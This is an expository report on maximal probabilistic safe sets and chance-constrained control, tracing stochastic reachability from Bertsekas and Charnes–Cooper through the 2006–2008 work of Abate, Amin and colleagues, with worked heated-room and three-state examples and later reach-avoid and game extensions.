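# Maximal probabilistic safe sets and chance-constrained control, from stochastic reachability to safe learning

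## Safe states, random disturbances and chance constraints before 2006

In control theory, a maximal probabilistic safe set contains every starting state from which some controller can keep a randomly disturbed system within given limits, for a stated time, with at least a chosen probability. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) lists air traffic control, self-driving cars and medicine among the fields that need such guarantees. Researchers named the set between 2006 and 2008 in work on stochastic reachability analysis, which calculates how likely a random system is to enter or avoid a region. The set combines two older ideas. By the early 1970s, control theorists could describe the states from which a controller can keep a system within limits under any disturbance. Operations researchers had been writing plans since the 1950s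 with constraints that only had to hold with a given probability.

### A heated room as a random system

A heated room is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its *state*, the quantity that describes the system at a given moment, is the temperature. Every ten minutes a controller measures the temperature and chooses an *input*, heater on or heater off. The next temperature depends on both, and also on a *disturbance* that nobody controls: a door opens, the sun comes out, people arrive. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, used a two-room version as their test case. With their numbers, but without the second room and the occasional failures of the heater switch, the temperature x changes from step k to step k + 1 as follows:

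x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.0167 × (6 − x(k)) + 0.8 × u(k) + w(k)

The outdoor temperature is 6 °C, and u(k) is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The disturbance w(k) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.06, so its standard deviation is about 0.24 °C. Without the disturbance, a room at 20 °C loses 0.23 °C in ten minutes with the heater off and gains 0.57 °C with it on.

Because of w(k), the present temperature and the input determine only a probability distribution over next temperatures, here a Gaussian centred on the value that the equation gives without w(k). The *transition kernel* is the rule that assigns such a distribution to every pair of state and input, and the probabilities it contains are the *transition probabilities*. Abate and colleagues assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent, so once the present temperature is known, earlier temperatures do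 not improve a forecast. A system with this property is a controlled Markov process.

A *policy* is the rule by which the controller chooses its inputs. "Heat below 19.75 °C, otherwise switch off" is a Markov policy, because it uses only the current state. A Markov policy may change from step to step, since the best setting at noon need not be the best one ten minutes before the end of the day. A more general policy may use the whole history of temperatures and inputs. With either kind, the inputs depend on what has happened so far, unlike those in a timetable fixed in the morning.

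Two more choices complete the problem. The *constraint set* A holds the permitted states, here the temperatures from 17.5 to 22 °C. The *horizon* N is the number of steps that matter, here 60, or ten hours. The *safety probability* of a policy from a starting temperature x(0) is then

P( x(k) lies in A for every k = 0, 1, …, N ).

One excursion at any step makes the whole run a failure, and a later return to the permitted range does not repair it.

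The risk of leaving the range depends heavily on the starting temperature. At 17.5 °C with the heater on, the chance of falling below the lower limit within ten minutes is about 0.7%. At 22 °C, the controller's best option is to switch the heater off, but the chance of exceeding the upper limit at the next step is still about 14%, because an unheated room cools slowly compared with the size of the disturbance. From 20 °C with the heater off, the chance of leaving the range in one step is below 10⁻¹⁹, but it matters that this chance is not zero.

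### Staying within the limits for ever

Without probabilities, a controller either can or cannot keep the room within its range from a given starting temperature. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied controllers that guarantee that the system is in a specified region over a finite time, despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, removed the time limit. His formulation needs only the set of values that the disturbance can take, not their probabilities.

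Given a region X, Bertsekas defined R\*(X) as the set of starting states in X from which some feedback controller keeps the state in X at every later step, for every admissible sequence of disturbances. From any state in R\*(X), the controller has an input that keeps the next state in R\*(X) for every admissible disturbance. Later authors call a set with this property a *robust controlled invariant set*. R\*(X) is the largest such set in X and contains all the others. Bertsekas also showed that if a controller whose rule changes over time can keep the state in X forever, so can a controller with a single fixed rule.

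In the room example, a small increase in the disturbance bound can make R\* empty. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.25 °C in either direction, R\* contains every temperature from 17.5 to 22 °C. At 22 °C an unheated room loses 0.27 °C per step, more than the worst disturbance can add, and at 17.5 °C the heater adds 0.61 °C, more than the worst disturbance can remove. If the bound is 0.3 °C, R\* is empty, because a disturbance of +0.3 °C at every step drives even an unheated room towards 24 °C, so the temperature eventually passes 22 °C from any start. From 19 °C this takes over nine hours.

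Keeping the state safe forever is also a stricter requirement than keeping it safe for any chosen finite number of steps. Bertsekas constructed a one-dimensional system with starting states from which, for any number of steps fixed in advance, some controller succeeds, but the controller depends on that number and none succeeds indefinitely. He proved that the two requirements are equivalent under conditions that many engineering problems meet, for instance when the permitted states and inputs form closed, bounded sets, the dynamics are continuous and the disturbance is added to the next state.

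He noted that the approach treats large and small violations as equally bad, which may be undesirable in some situations. The safety probability also ignores the size of a violation, so a run that reaches 22.1 °C fails just as one that reaches 30 °C does.

Gaussian noise is a more serious difficulty because it is unbounded. If the admissible disturbances include every real number, then from any temperature some disturbance pushes the room out of its range in one step, so R\* is empty. Kofman, De Doná and colleagues (2014) state in *Computation of Continuous-Time Probabilistic Invariant Sets and Ultimate Bounds* that invariant sets require bounded disturbances, and so generally do not exist under Gaussian white noise. The exceptions are systems in which the noise fades out or cannot push the state towards the limits.

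Bertsekas mentions the alternative of requiring that the limits hold at each time with probability one. The room cannot meet this requirement, because its temperature has some chance of leaving the limits at every step. Requiring a lower probability does not help if the horizon stays infinite. Even at the safest temperature, the chance of leaving in the next step exceeds some fixed positive number, so the chance of staying within the limits for n steps shrinks to zero as n grows. Schmid and colleagues note that the same holds for stochastic systems generally, under mild assumptions on their dynamics.

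An engineer could instead cut off the tails of the Gaussian distribution and treat what remains as a bounded disturbance, but this works poorly for the room. A cut at 0.25 °C, about one standard deviation, makes the whole temperature range safe forever but ignores nearly a third of all disturbances, while a cut at 0.3 °C or higher makes none of the range safe. The worst-case calculation ignores how likely each sequence of disturbances is. The sequence that defeats the controller from 19 °C consists of 56 consecutive upward disturbances of at least 0.3 °C, which independent Gaussian noise produces with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

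### Constraints that hold with a given probability

Operations researchers had met the same objection to worst-case reasoning in the 1950s, when Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were helping Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil. The resulting paper, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958), says that a schedule had to account for uncertain weather and demand, several refineries, limited storage and minimum stocks.

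In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recalled how the method arose. The team first modelled the problem as a game against nature, with limits on what nature could do, but the model still implied that the weather had "clairvoyant malevolence", which seemed unrealistic. The company's policy was also to meet all demand, although some possible winters would have produced more demand than it could supply. The team found that this had already happened several times, and that measures outside the company's control had eased the crisis. A constraint requiring the company to meet demand in every possible winter would therefore have made the planning problem insoluble.

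Their answer was to describe the weather by a probability distribution and to write the policy as a rule that holds almost all the time. Charnes and Cooper gave the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). A *chance constraint* has the form

P( g(x, b) ≥ 0 ) ≥ α,

where b stands for the random quantities, x for the decisions, and g(x, b) ≥ 0 for the condition that ought to hold, such as "supply covers demand". The planner sets the required probability α, which corresponds to 1 − ε in the language of safe sets, and then looks for the decisions with the best expected cost among those that satisfy the constraint.

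Charnes and colleagues distinguish decisions fixed at the start from *decision rules*, which respond to what the planner has observed so far. Such a rule, which a control engineer would call a policy, can make this month's production depend on last month's weather but not on next month's. Charnes and colleagues also consider "clairvoyant" rules, which use future random values. Nobody could use such a rule in practice, but its cost bounds what any real rule can achieve and shows what better information would be worth.

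The two traditions address different problems for the same kind of system. A chance-constrained programme is usually solved for one given starting situation, to find the acceptable plan with the lowest objective value. The set R\* contains all the starting states from which the limits can be guaranteed to hold. A maximal probabilistic safe set is defined in the same way, except that the limits need only hold with a given probability.

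### One step or the whole run

When a plan has several conditions to meet, the required probability can apply to each condition separately or to all of them together. Charnes and colleagues call these individual and joint chance constraints. Miller and Wagner studied joint constraints in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) and found that, under certain restrictions, a deterministic nonlinear programme can represent them.

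In control, the conditions usually refer to successive time steps. A *stagewise chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, while a *joint chance constraint* limits the probability of any violation during the whole run. The two can be worded almost identically in a specification ("the room stays in range with 99% probability") yet permit very different behavior.

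Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of failure at each of 60 steps, independent of the past. It meets a stagewise requirement of 99%. The probability that it gets through the whole run without a failure is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.547,

or about 55%. A joint requirement of 99% would, under the same independence, allow a failure probability of only about 0.017% per step.

The independence assumption is doubtful for a room, since a room that is too warm now will probably be too warm in ten minutes. If the violations all fell in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs would have none. If no run contained more than one violation, only 40% of runs would have none. In both cases the stagewise figure is 99% and the average number of bad steps per run is 0.6. The stagewise constraint therefore bounds the average time the system spends outside its limits, but does not determine how many runs contain a violation.

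Planners who want a joint guarantee often divide the permitted risk among the steps, for example 1% divided by 60. Boole's inequality makes this valid however the steps depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The method is more cautious than necessary when violations cluster in the same runs, because the sum counts each of those runs once per violation. Schmid and colleagues call such approximations conservative, especially over long horizons.

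The right constraint depends on the harm. A stagewise limit works well for an office that can be slightly cold for ten minutes now and then. Even one collision is too many, so the constraint there has to be on the joint probability of staying safe at every step. Schmid and colleagues argue that over a finite horizon, a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful than a stagewise one. They say stagewise constraints are popular for infinite horizons because the joint probability of safety is usually zero in that case.

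### Risk and confidence

Everything so far assumes that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. If she has to learn about them from data, a safety claim involves two probabilities instead of one, and they are easy to confuse because both are small.

Suppose the engineer fixes a heating policy and a starting temperature, then records 459 independent ten-hour runs without an excursion. If the true risk of an excursion were above 1%, the probability of seeing none in 459 runs would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. She can therefore state with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. The 1% in this statement is the *risk level* ε, which concerns the room. Even if the statement is correct, up to one run in a hundred may have an excursion. The 99% is the *confidence* 1 − δ, which concerns the data, where δ is the chance of recording 459 runs without an excursion even though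 the true risk is above ε.

She needs 1,375 clean runs to reduce δ from 1% to one in a million, only three times as many as before. She needs 4,603, ten times as many, to show with the original confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. She can reduce the risk itself only with a better policy or a better heater, not with more data.

Control engineers were making this distinction well before 2006. Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, derived the number of samples that suffices to estimate a probability with an accuracy and a confidence chosen in advance. A harder case arises when the engineer uses the same samples to choose the design. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a sufficient number of samples for convex design problems:

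N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + d)

Here N is the number of samples, not time steps, and d is the number of quantities the optimisation can adjust. A larger d requires more samples because it gives the designer more freedom to fit them. In their example, designing a compensator for a system with uncertain parameters takes 5,206 samples when d = 3, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This ε is the share of possible systems for which the design misses its target, not the chance of an excursion during a run, so the symbol's meaning varies between papers. Abate and colleagues work with known transition probabilities, and their definitions contain an ε but no δ.

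## The maximal probabilistic safe set is defined and computed, 2006 to 2008

The control engineers Saurabh Amin, Alessandro Abate and Shankar Sastry at Berkeley, Maria Prandini in Milan and John Lygeros in Patras named the maximal probabilistic safe set. Earlier researchers had mostly calculated how likely a random process is to enter an unsafe region when no controller steers it. In 2006 Amin, Abate and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, asked how far a controller can reduce that probability, and from which starting states it can reduce it far enough. They treated this as an optimal control problem of maximising the probability of staying safe. That December Abate, Amin and colleagues, in *Probabilistic reachability and safe sets computation for discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, restated the problem in terms of failure and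 tried it on limits that change over time. Abate and colleagues published the full proofs in the journal *Automatica* in 2008.

### Systems with modes

All three papers concern *hybrid* systems, whose state has a discrete part, the *mode*, and a continuous part. In a heated room, for example, the mode is whether the heater is on or off, and the continuous part is the temperature. Each step of the model has two random draws. The first gives the next mode, with probabilities that may depend on the current state and the input. The second gives the next continuous value, from one distribution if the mode stays the same and from another, the *reset*, if it changes.

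This scheme covers several kinds of switching. If a heater responds to a command only 80% of the time, its mode changes with probability 0.8. If a system must leave a mode once its temperature passes a threshold, the probability of remaining in that mode is zero beyond it.

The two draws together form a transition kernel, so a hybrid system of this kind is a controlled Markov process. The definitions and recursions below hold for any such process, with or without modes. The engineers worked in discrete time because in continuous time it is technically difficult to establish which events have a well-defined probability.

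### The set for one policy and for the best policy

Write p(s, π) for the safety probability of policy π from starting state s, with constraint set A and horizon N. For a given risk level ε, the *probabilistic safe set* of the policy π is

S^π(ε) = { s : p(s, π) ≥ 1 − ε }.

It contains the starting states from which this particular policy is safe enough. The *maximal probabilistic safe set* uses the best policy available from each state:

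S\*(ε) = { s : sup over π of p(s, π) ≥ 1 − ε }.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no policy exceeds. It equals the maximum when some policy reaches it, but sometimes none does.

S\*(ε) is called "maximal" because it contains every S^π(ε). A state outside S^π(ε) may only need a better controller, but if it is also outside S\*(ε), no controller is good enough, and the engineer has to change the equipment, the limits, the horizon or the risk level. In chance-constrained programming terms, S\*(ε) is the set of starting states from which some policy satisfies a joint chance constraint at level 1 − ε, plus borderline states where no policy reaches the supremum.

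The set grows with ε. At ε = 1 it contains every state, and at ε = 0 it contains only the states from which the best probability of staying safe is exactly one. For the room with Gaussian disturbances, S\*(0) is empty for any horizon of one step or more, because the chance of leaving the range is above zero even from 20 °C.

*Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) still uses the name "maximal probabilistic safe set" for the same kind of set, with α in place of ε. The two 2006 papers use A for the unsafe set and its complement for the permitted states, whereas the 2008 paper and this report use A for the permitted states.

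### Working backwards from the last step

The definition compares all policies over all runs, which is hopeless to do directly. The way round this begins with the *indicator function* 1_A(s), which equals 1 if s is in A and 0 if it is not. Multiply the indicators along a run:

1_A(s(0)) × 1_A(s(1)) × … × 1_A(s(N)).

The product is 1 if the state was in A at every step and 0 otherwise. Because it takes only these two values, its expected value is the probability that it is 1, which is p(s, π).

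Most textbook control problems add up costs over time rather than taking a product. Adding up violations would give the expected number of steps outside the limits, which a stagewise chance constraint bounds. The product counts a run as a failure whether it has one violation or many.

Take a fixed policy first. Let V_k(s) be the probability of staying in A from step k to the end, given that the state at step k is s. At the last step nothing more can happen, so V_N(s) = 1_A(s). At any earlier step the state has to be in A now, and the rest of the run has to stay in A too. If the next state is s′, the rest succeeds with probability V_{k+1}(s′). Averaging over the possible next states gives

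V_k(s) = 1_A(s) × E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ],

where the policy's input at s determines the distribution of s′. After N of these steps the calculation arrives at V_0(s), which is p(s, π).

To find the best policy, the controller picks the input at each step that makes the average as large as possible:

V_N(s) = 1_A(s)

V_k(s) = 1_A(s) × sup over inputs u of E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ].

This method of solving the last decision first is *dynamic programming*. It works here because the average gives no next state a negative weight, so improving the prospects from any next state can never worsen the prospects from the present one. Whatever the controller does now, it should therefore continue with the best policy for the remaining steps. Amin and colleagues proved that V_0(s) is the supremum in the definition, and so

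S\*(ε) = { s : V_0(s) ≥ 1 − ε }.

A single calculation therefore gives the sets for every risk level, because ε enters only at the end, as a threshold.

With the worst case in place of the average over disturbances, the same recursion solves a finite-horizon version of the problem Bertsekas and Rhodes studied in 1971. V_k is then 1 at states from which a controller can guarantee safety for the remaining steps, and 0 at all other states.

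The December 2006 paper approaches the problem from the side of failure. The largest value of 1 − 1_A(s(k)) along a run is 1 if the state ever leaves A and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of leaving. Abate and colleagues call this the *max cost*. Its recursion is

W_N(s) = 1 − 1_A(s)

W_k(s) = 1 − 1_A(s) + 1_A(s) × inf over inputs u of E[ W_{k+1}(s′) ],

where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for a minimum. Outside A, W is 1, because the run has already failed. Inside A, it is the smallest achievable average of the next step's failure probability.

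The two recursions are equivalent, with W_k = 1 − V_k at every step. This equality holds at step N. If it holds at step k + 1, the average of W_{k+1} is one minus the average of V_{k+1}, so the input that minimizes one maximizes the other, and the equality also holds at step k. The choice between the two forms is therefore one of convenience. The 2006 engineers used the failure form for a first theorem on infinite horizons, and Laurenti and Lahijanian use it throughout *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023).

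All these recursions are restricted to Markov policies. Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that, under mild continuity conditions, the best deterministic Markov policy is as safe as the best policy of any kind, including those that use memory or randomness. Memory does not help because the past carries no further information about the next state once the controller knows the current one, and every run that is still safe has had zero violations.

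### A three-state example by hand

An example machine has three states: centre, edge and failed. The constraint set A consists of centre and edge, and a failed machine stays failed. At each step the controller chooses a gentle or a hard input.

| Present state | Input | To centre | To edge | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | gentle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Centre | hard | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Edge | gentle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
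| Edge | hard | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 |

With no steps to go, V is 1 at the centre and the edge and 0 in the failed state. With one step to go, the gentle action cannot fail from the centre, so the value there is 1. From the edge, the gentle action succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the hard one with probability 0.85, so the best value is 0.85.

With two steps to go, the controller weights those results by the probabilities of reaching each state. From the centre, gentle gives

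0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985,

while hard gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. From the edge, gentle gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.755 and hard gives 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. One more round completes the table below. Each entry is the safety probability if the controller uses the input in question now and the best inputs afterwards, with the better choice in bold.

| Steps to go | Centre, gentle | Centre, hard | Edge, gentle | Edge, hard |
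|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0.95 | 0.8 | **0.85** |
| 2 | **0.985** | 0.95 | 0.755 | **0.85** |
| 3 | **0.9715** | 0.936 | 0.748 | **0.837** |

Over a three-step horizon, the maximal probability of staying safe is 0.9715 from the centre and 0.837 from the edge. S\*(0.05) requires a probability of at least 0.95, so it contains only the centre. S\*(0.2) requires at least 0.8, so it contains both the centre and the edge.

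S\*(0.02) contains the states from which the system can stay safe with probability at least 0.98. Over two steps, the probability from the centre is 0.985, so the set includes the centre. Over three steps, it falls to 0.9715 and the set is empty. Only the number of steps differs between the two calculations, so calling a state "98% safe" is meaningless without specifying the horizon.

The best policy is to choose the gentle input at the centre and the hard input at the edge. Over three steps, a controller that always chooses gentle stays safe with probability 0.956 from the centre and 0.712 from the edge, and one that always chooses hard does so with probability 0.857 and 0.767. For either of these policies, S^π(0.2) contains only the centre. The edge belongs to S\*(0.2) only because the controller can choose its input based on the state. Feedback also reduces the risk from the centre. The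 best of the eight input sequences fixed in advance is gentle every time, and it has a failure risk of 4.4%, compared with 2.85% for the best policy.

Even this toy problem has 64 deterministic Markov policies for three steps, because the controller has two choices in each of two states at each step. The recursion computes only 12 averages. For 60 steps there are about 10³⁶ policies, but the recursion computes only 240 averages.

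The example also shows how S\*(ε) differs from Bertsekas's set R\*. A suitable controller can keep the state in R\* at every later step. By contrast, a run that starts at the centre, inside S\*(0.05), moves to the edge with probability 0.1, and from there the best chance of surviving the two remaining steps is 0.85. The state is then still in A, but no longer in the set of states that are 95% safe for the time remaining. The figure of 0.9715 already includes such runs. It is calculated at the start for the whole run, so an engineer who reassesses the risk halfway through may find it much higher than ε. Probabilistic controlled invariant sets, a later idea, instead require the trajectory to stay in the same set of states that the guarantee covers.

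Computer scientists make closely related calculations when they check finite Markov chains against specifications written in a formal logic such as Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL). *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) extends PCTL to chains with uncountably many states and relates several of its operators to dynamic programming.

### When a best policy exists

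A *maximally safe policy* is a single policy that achieves the supremum from every state in A. One exists in the three-state example, and whenever the controller has a finite number of inputs, because at each step some input must give the largest average.

With a continuous range of inputs, there may be no safest policy. Suppose the controller chooses an input u from 0 to 1. The system fails at the next step with probability u if u is positive, and with certainty if u is 0. A smaller positive u is always safer, so no choice of u is safest. The supremum of the safety probability is 1, so the starting state belongs to S\*(0), even though every policy has a positive chance of failure.

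Abate and colleagues give a condition that rules out such cases. For each state in A, each step and each number λ, the inputs for which E[V_{k+1}(s′)] is at least λ must form a compact set. When inputs are real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. In the dial example, with one step to go, this set contains every input from 0 to 1 − λ except 0 itself, so it is not closed. In the first 2006 paper the inequality is reversed, and that version does not exclude the dial.

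Even when no policy is maximally safe, the practical loss is small. The 2008 proof shows that for any positive margin, a single Markov policy comes within that margin of the highest probability of staying safe from every starting state. An engineer who accepts a risk slightly above ε can therefore use one controller for all of S\*(ε).

The compactness condition is awkward to check because it refers to V_{k+1}, which the engineer must compute first. Later authors replaced it with conditions on the system itself. Laurenti and Lahijanian assume a compact set of inputs and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and the input. The dial violates the continuity assumption because its failure probability jumps at 0. *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) gives alternative conditions. A best policy exists and S\*(ε) is closed if the next state is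 a continuous function of the present state, input and disturbance, the inputs form a compact set, and the constraint set is closed.

Vinod and Oishi also showed that S\*(ε) is convex if the dynamics are linear, the constraint set is convex, the input set is convex and compact, and the disturbance has a log-concave density, such as a Gaussian. Convexity means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. A heater with adjustable power satisfies these conditions, but one that is either on or off does not, because its two inputs do not form a convex set.

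### Two rooms and one active heater

The main test in the 2008 paper is a pair of adjacent rooms, each with a heater, of which only one can run at a time. The system has three modes: heating room 1, heating room 2, and off. The limits and the horizon are those of the single room described earlier, 17.5 to 22 °C for 60 steps of ten minutes. The equation for room 1 gains a term for the neighbouring room, and room 2 has the same equation with the roles exchanged and 0.9333 in place of 0.8:

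x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.0167 × (6 − x₁(k)) + 0.022 × (x₂(k) − x₁(k)) + 0.8 × h₁(k) + n₁(k)

Here h₁ is 1 when the heater in room 1 is running, and the term with 0.022 describes heat passing between the rooms. The disturbance n₁ is the same Gaussian as before and is independent of the one in room 2. To replace the heat that both rooms lose to the outside near 20 °C, the heating has to run slightly more than half of the time, divided between the two rooms.

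When the controller commands a change of mode, the change happens with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the mode stays the same, which represents a delay, and with probability 0.1 the system goes to the third mode, which represents a fault. A command to stay in the current mode always succeeds. During the step when the mode changes, the temperatures still follow the old mode.

For each command, the recursion therefore averages V_{k+1} over the possible next modes, with probabilities such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and over the Gaussian distribution of the next pair of temperatures. Because temperature is continuous, Abate and colleagues could not compute this average exactly. *Computational Approaches to Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Amin and colleagues, 2007) describes the approximation on a grid. The finest grid divides each room's range into 45 intervals of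 0.1 °C, which makes 6,075 combinations of two temperatures and a mode.

The 2008 paper maps the sets for a system that starts with the heating off, at nine safety levels from 0.5 to 0.97. As the safety level rises, each set lies inside the previous one, and the sets shrink from most of the permitted square to a region in its interior. The region for 0.97 shows that the controller can do well despite the unreliable switching. A failure risk of 3% over ten hours corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.05% per step.

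The sets are not symmetrical, because the outdoor temperature of 6 °C cools both rooms. With the published parameters, about 74% of runs that start at the warmest corner of the square, with both rooms at 22 °C and the heating off, are still inside it after the first step. From the coldest corner, with both rooms at 17.5 °C, fewer than 5% are, because the rooms keep cooling for the first ten minutes before any heating the controller orders takes effect.

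Abate and colleagues also simulated runs under the maximally safe policy from random starting points in the permitted square. Most runs moved towards the middle, and those that left the square had started near its boundary.

The computed policy hardly changed from step to step until the very end of the horizon, although in principle the best command depends on the time as well as the state. At the last step all commands are equally good, because a change of mode can no longer affect the temperatures in time. Earlier on, so many steps remain that one more or fewer makes little difference. The engineers concluded that a controller could use the policy for step 0 throughout and be nearly as safe, without storing 60 separate maps. They based this on the similarity of the maps and did not report how much the simpler controller lowers the probability of staying safe.

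The end effect is clearer in the one-room thermostat example from the first 2006 paper, which runs for 600 one-minute steps. Far from the end, the best policy is to command a switch while the temperature is still well inside the range. Close to the end, it is mostly to keep the heater in its current state unless the temperature is near a limit. Amin and colleagues tried three ranges and reported safety probabilities, averaged over starting states, of 0.991 for 70 to 80 °F, 0.978 for 72 to 78 °F and 0.802 for 74 to 76 °F. In the narrowest range, no starting state had a safety probability above about 0.86, so S\*(0.1) was empty.

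The thermostat's printed parameters cannot have produced these numbers. Under those parameters, a room at 75 °F would lose more than 6 °F in a minute with the heater off and gain about 3.5 °F with it on, so no policy could keep the room within a two-degree band for long. The pattern in the numbers is credible, but the two-room study is the better source for actual figures.

The 2007 paper adds a case in which the commands available to the controller limit the safe set. This case has three rooms, still with one heater, and a required safety level of 0.95. With all 13 commands for moving the heater and switching it on or off, the safe set shrank as the number of remaining steps grew. When Abate and colleagues permitted fewer moves, the set soon became very small and then empty.

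### Moving limits and limits on cost

The constraint set can vary from step to step. If A(k) is the set of permitted states at step k, the only change to the recursion is that the indicator in V_N uses A(N) and the indicator in V_k uses A(k). The method can then handle *regulation*, in which the controller has to bring the system close to a desired value and hold it there. The engineer describes this task as a permitted region that starts wide and narrows over time.

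Abate and colleagues tried this in December 2006 on a room that starts anywhere between 70 and 80 °F and has to be within one degree of 75 °F from minute 300 to minute 600. They compared three ways of narrowing the range. The first kept the full range until minute 300 and then narrowed it at once, the second began narrowing it at minute 150, and the third narrowed it steadily from the start. The safety probability was almost the same in all three, and marginally higher for the first. It cannot rise from one to the next, because each range lies inside the previous one at every step, and a policy that stays within a narrower range also stays within a wider one. The safe sets grew as more time was allowed for reaching the narrow band.

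Vinod and Oishi made the moving set their general case and called it a *target tube*, the term Bertsekas and Rhodes had used for problems with bounded disturbances. In their small example, the state follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where the input can be at most 0.1 in either direction and the Gaussian disturbance has variance 0.001. The state must lie between −0.6ᵏ and 0.6ᵏ at each step k, for five steps. Although the tube begins at ±1, the state would have to start within 0.516 of zero even without a disturbance, because the tube narrows to ±0.216 by step 3 and three inputs can move the state by at most 0.3. The set for a safety level of 0.8 is smaller still, since a start at 0.516 gives at best about an even chance of being inside the tube at step 3.

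Real controllers also have to keep costs down, but the recursion does not account for cost. Abate and colleagues suggest adding it to the state. Their example limits how many times the heating switches. The engineer adds a counter to the state, raises it by one at each switch, and extends the constraint set to require that the counter stay at or below the limit. A run then counts as safe only if the temperatures stay in range and the heating does not switch too many times.

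In the three-state machine, suppose the controller can use the hard input at most once in three steps. The state must now include whether that input has been used. From the centre, the best safety probability is still 0.9715, because the controller never benefits from a second hard input within three steps. From the edge, it falls from 0.837 to 0.833, because a controller that uses the hard input on the first step cannot use it again if the machine returns to the centre and then revisits the edge. At a required level of 0.835, the limit therefore removes the edge from the maximal probabilistic safe set.

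This method determines whether a controller can meet the limits and the budget together with sufficient probability. It does not find the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that are safe enough, which is the goal of Charnes and Cooper's chance-constrained programmes. Abate and colleagues describe the method as a relaxed version of that kind of problem and note that the extra variable enlarges the state. On the finest two-room grid, a counter that allows up to 20 switches would raise the number of combinations from 6,075 to 127,575.

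## Targets, adversaries, infinite time and tail risk, from 2010

The definition of the maximal probabilistic safe set S\*(ε) assumes that the controller only has to stay inside the constraint set A, that it faces no adversary, that the horizon is finite and that all violations are equally bad. From 2010 onwards, control engineers dropped these assumptions one at a time. Dropping each one gives a different set of starting states, often with only a small change to the recursion.

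### Reaching a target

Many tasks require a system to reach a target safely, as when a drone has to arrive over its landing pad without hitting anything on the way. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, extended the method of Abate and colleagues to such *reach-avoid* problems. The engineer chooses a target set K inside the safe set A, and a run succeeds if the state enters K by step N without first leaving A, regardless of what happens afterwards.

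Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013), in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, write the success of a run as a sum of products:

1_K(s(0)) + Σ 1_{A∖K}(s(0)) × … × 1_{A∖K}(s(j−1)) × 1_K(s(j)), summed over j = 1, …, N.

Here A∖K is the part of A outside the target. The term for step j equals 1 only if the state first enters K at that step, having spent all the earlier steps in A∖K. A run has at most one first arrival, so the sum is 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of success. The recursion becomes

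V_N(s) = 1_K(s)

V_k(s) = 1_K(s) + 1_{A∖K}(s) × sup over inputs u of E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ].

The reach-avoid set at risk level ε contains the states where V_0 is at least 1 − ε.

If the three-state machine starts at the edge and the target is the centre, the hard input reaches the target in one step with probability 0.85. Trying the gentle input first and then the hard one gives only 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.755, so the best probability is 0.85 for any horizon of at least one step. The best probability of avoiding failure for three steps is lower, 0.837, because the machine must keep avoiding failure after it reaches the centre. For three steps, the edge therefore belongs to the reach-avoid set at ε = 0.15 but not to S\*(0.15). A longer horizon gives the controller more time to reach the target but also more steps over which it must stay safe, so reach-avoid sets can only grow with N while S\*(ε)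 can only shrink.

Safety is the special case in which the target is the complement of A and the controller minimises the probability of reaching it. This gives the failure recursion of December 2006.

### An opponent who moves second

Random noise is a poor model of another pilot or of someone attacking a network. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues (2011), in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, added a second decision-maker, whose input d also affects the transition probabilities and whose aim is to make the controller fail. The 2013 paper gives the full proofs. In the reach-avoid recursion, the best input is now the best against the worst reply:

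V_k(s) = 1_K(s) + 1_{A∖K}(s) × sup over u of inf over d of E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ].

For pure safety, the right-hand side is 1_A(s) times the same max-min expression, and the recursion starts from V_N = 1_A. It reduces to the recursion of Abate and colleagues when there is no opponent, and to the worst-case recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes when there is no noise.

The order "sup, then inf" means that the opponent sees the controller's input before choosing its own. An example from Ding and colleagues shows how this order affects the probability of success. In one mode of their system, a number v changes to 2v + u + d + η, where the controller's input u and the opponent's input d lie between −1 and 1 and the noise η is uniform on the same interval. The controller has one step to bring v within 0.25 of zero. From v = 0.3 with no opponent, it cancels the 2v term with u = −0.6 and succeeds with probability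 1/4. An opponent who moves second can halve this to 1/8 by choosing d = 1 or d = −1. If the controller moved second instead, it could offset enough of the opponent's input to restore the probability to 1/4.

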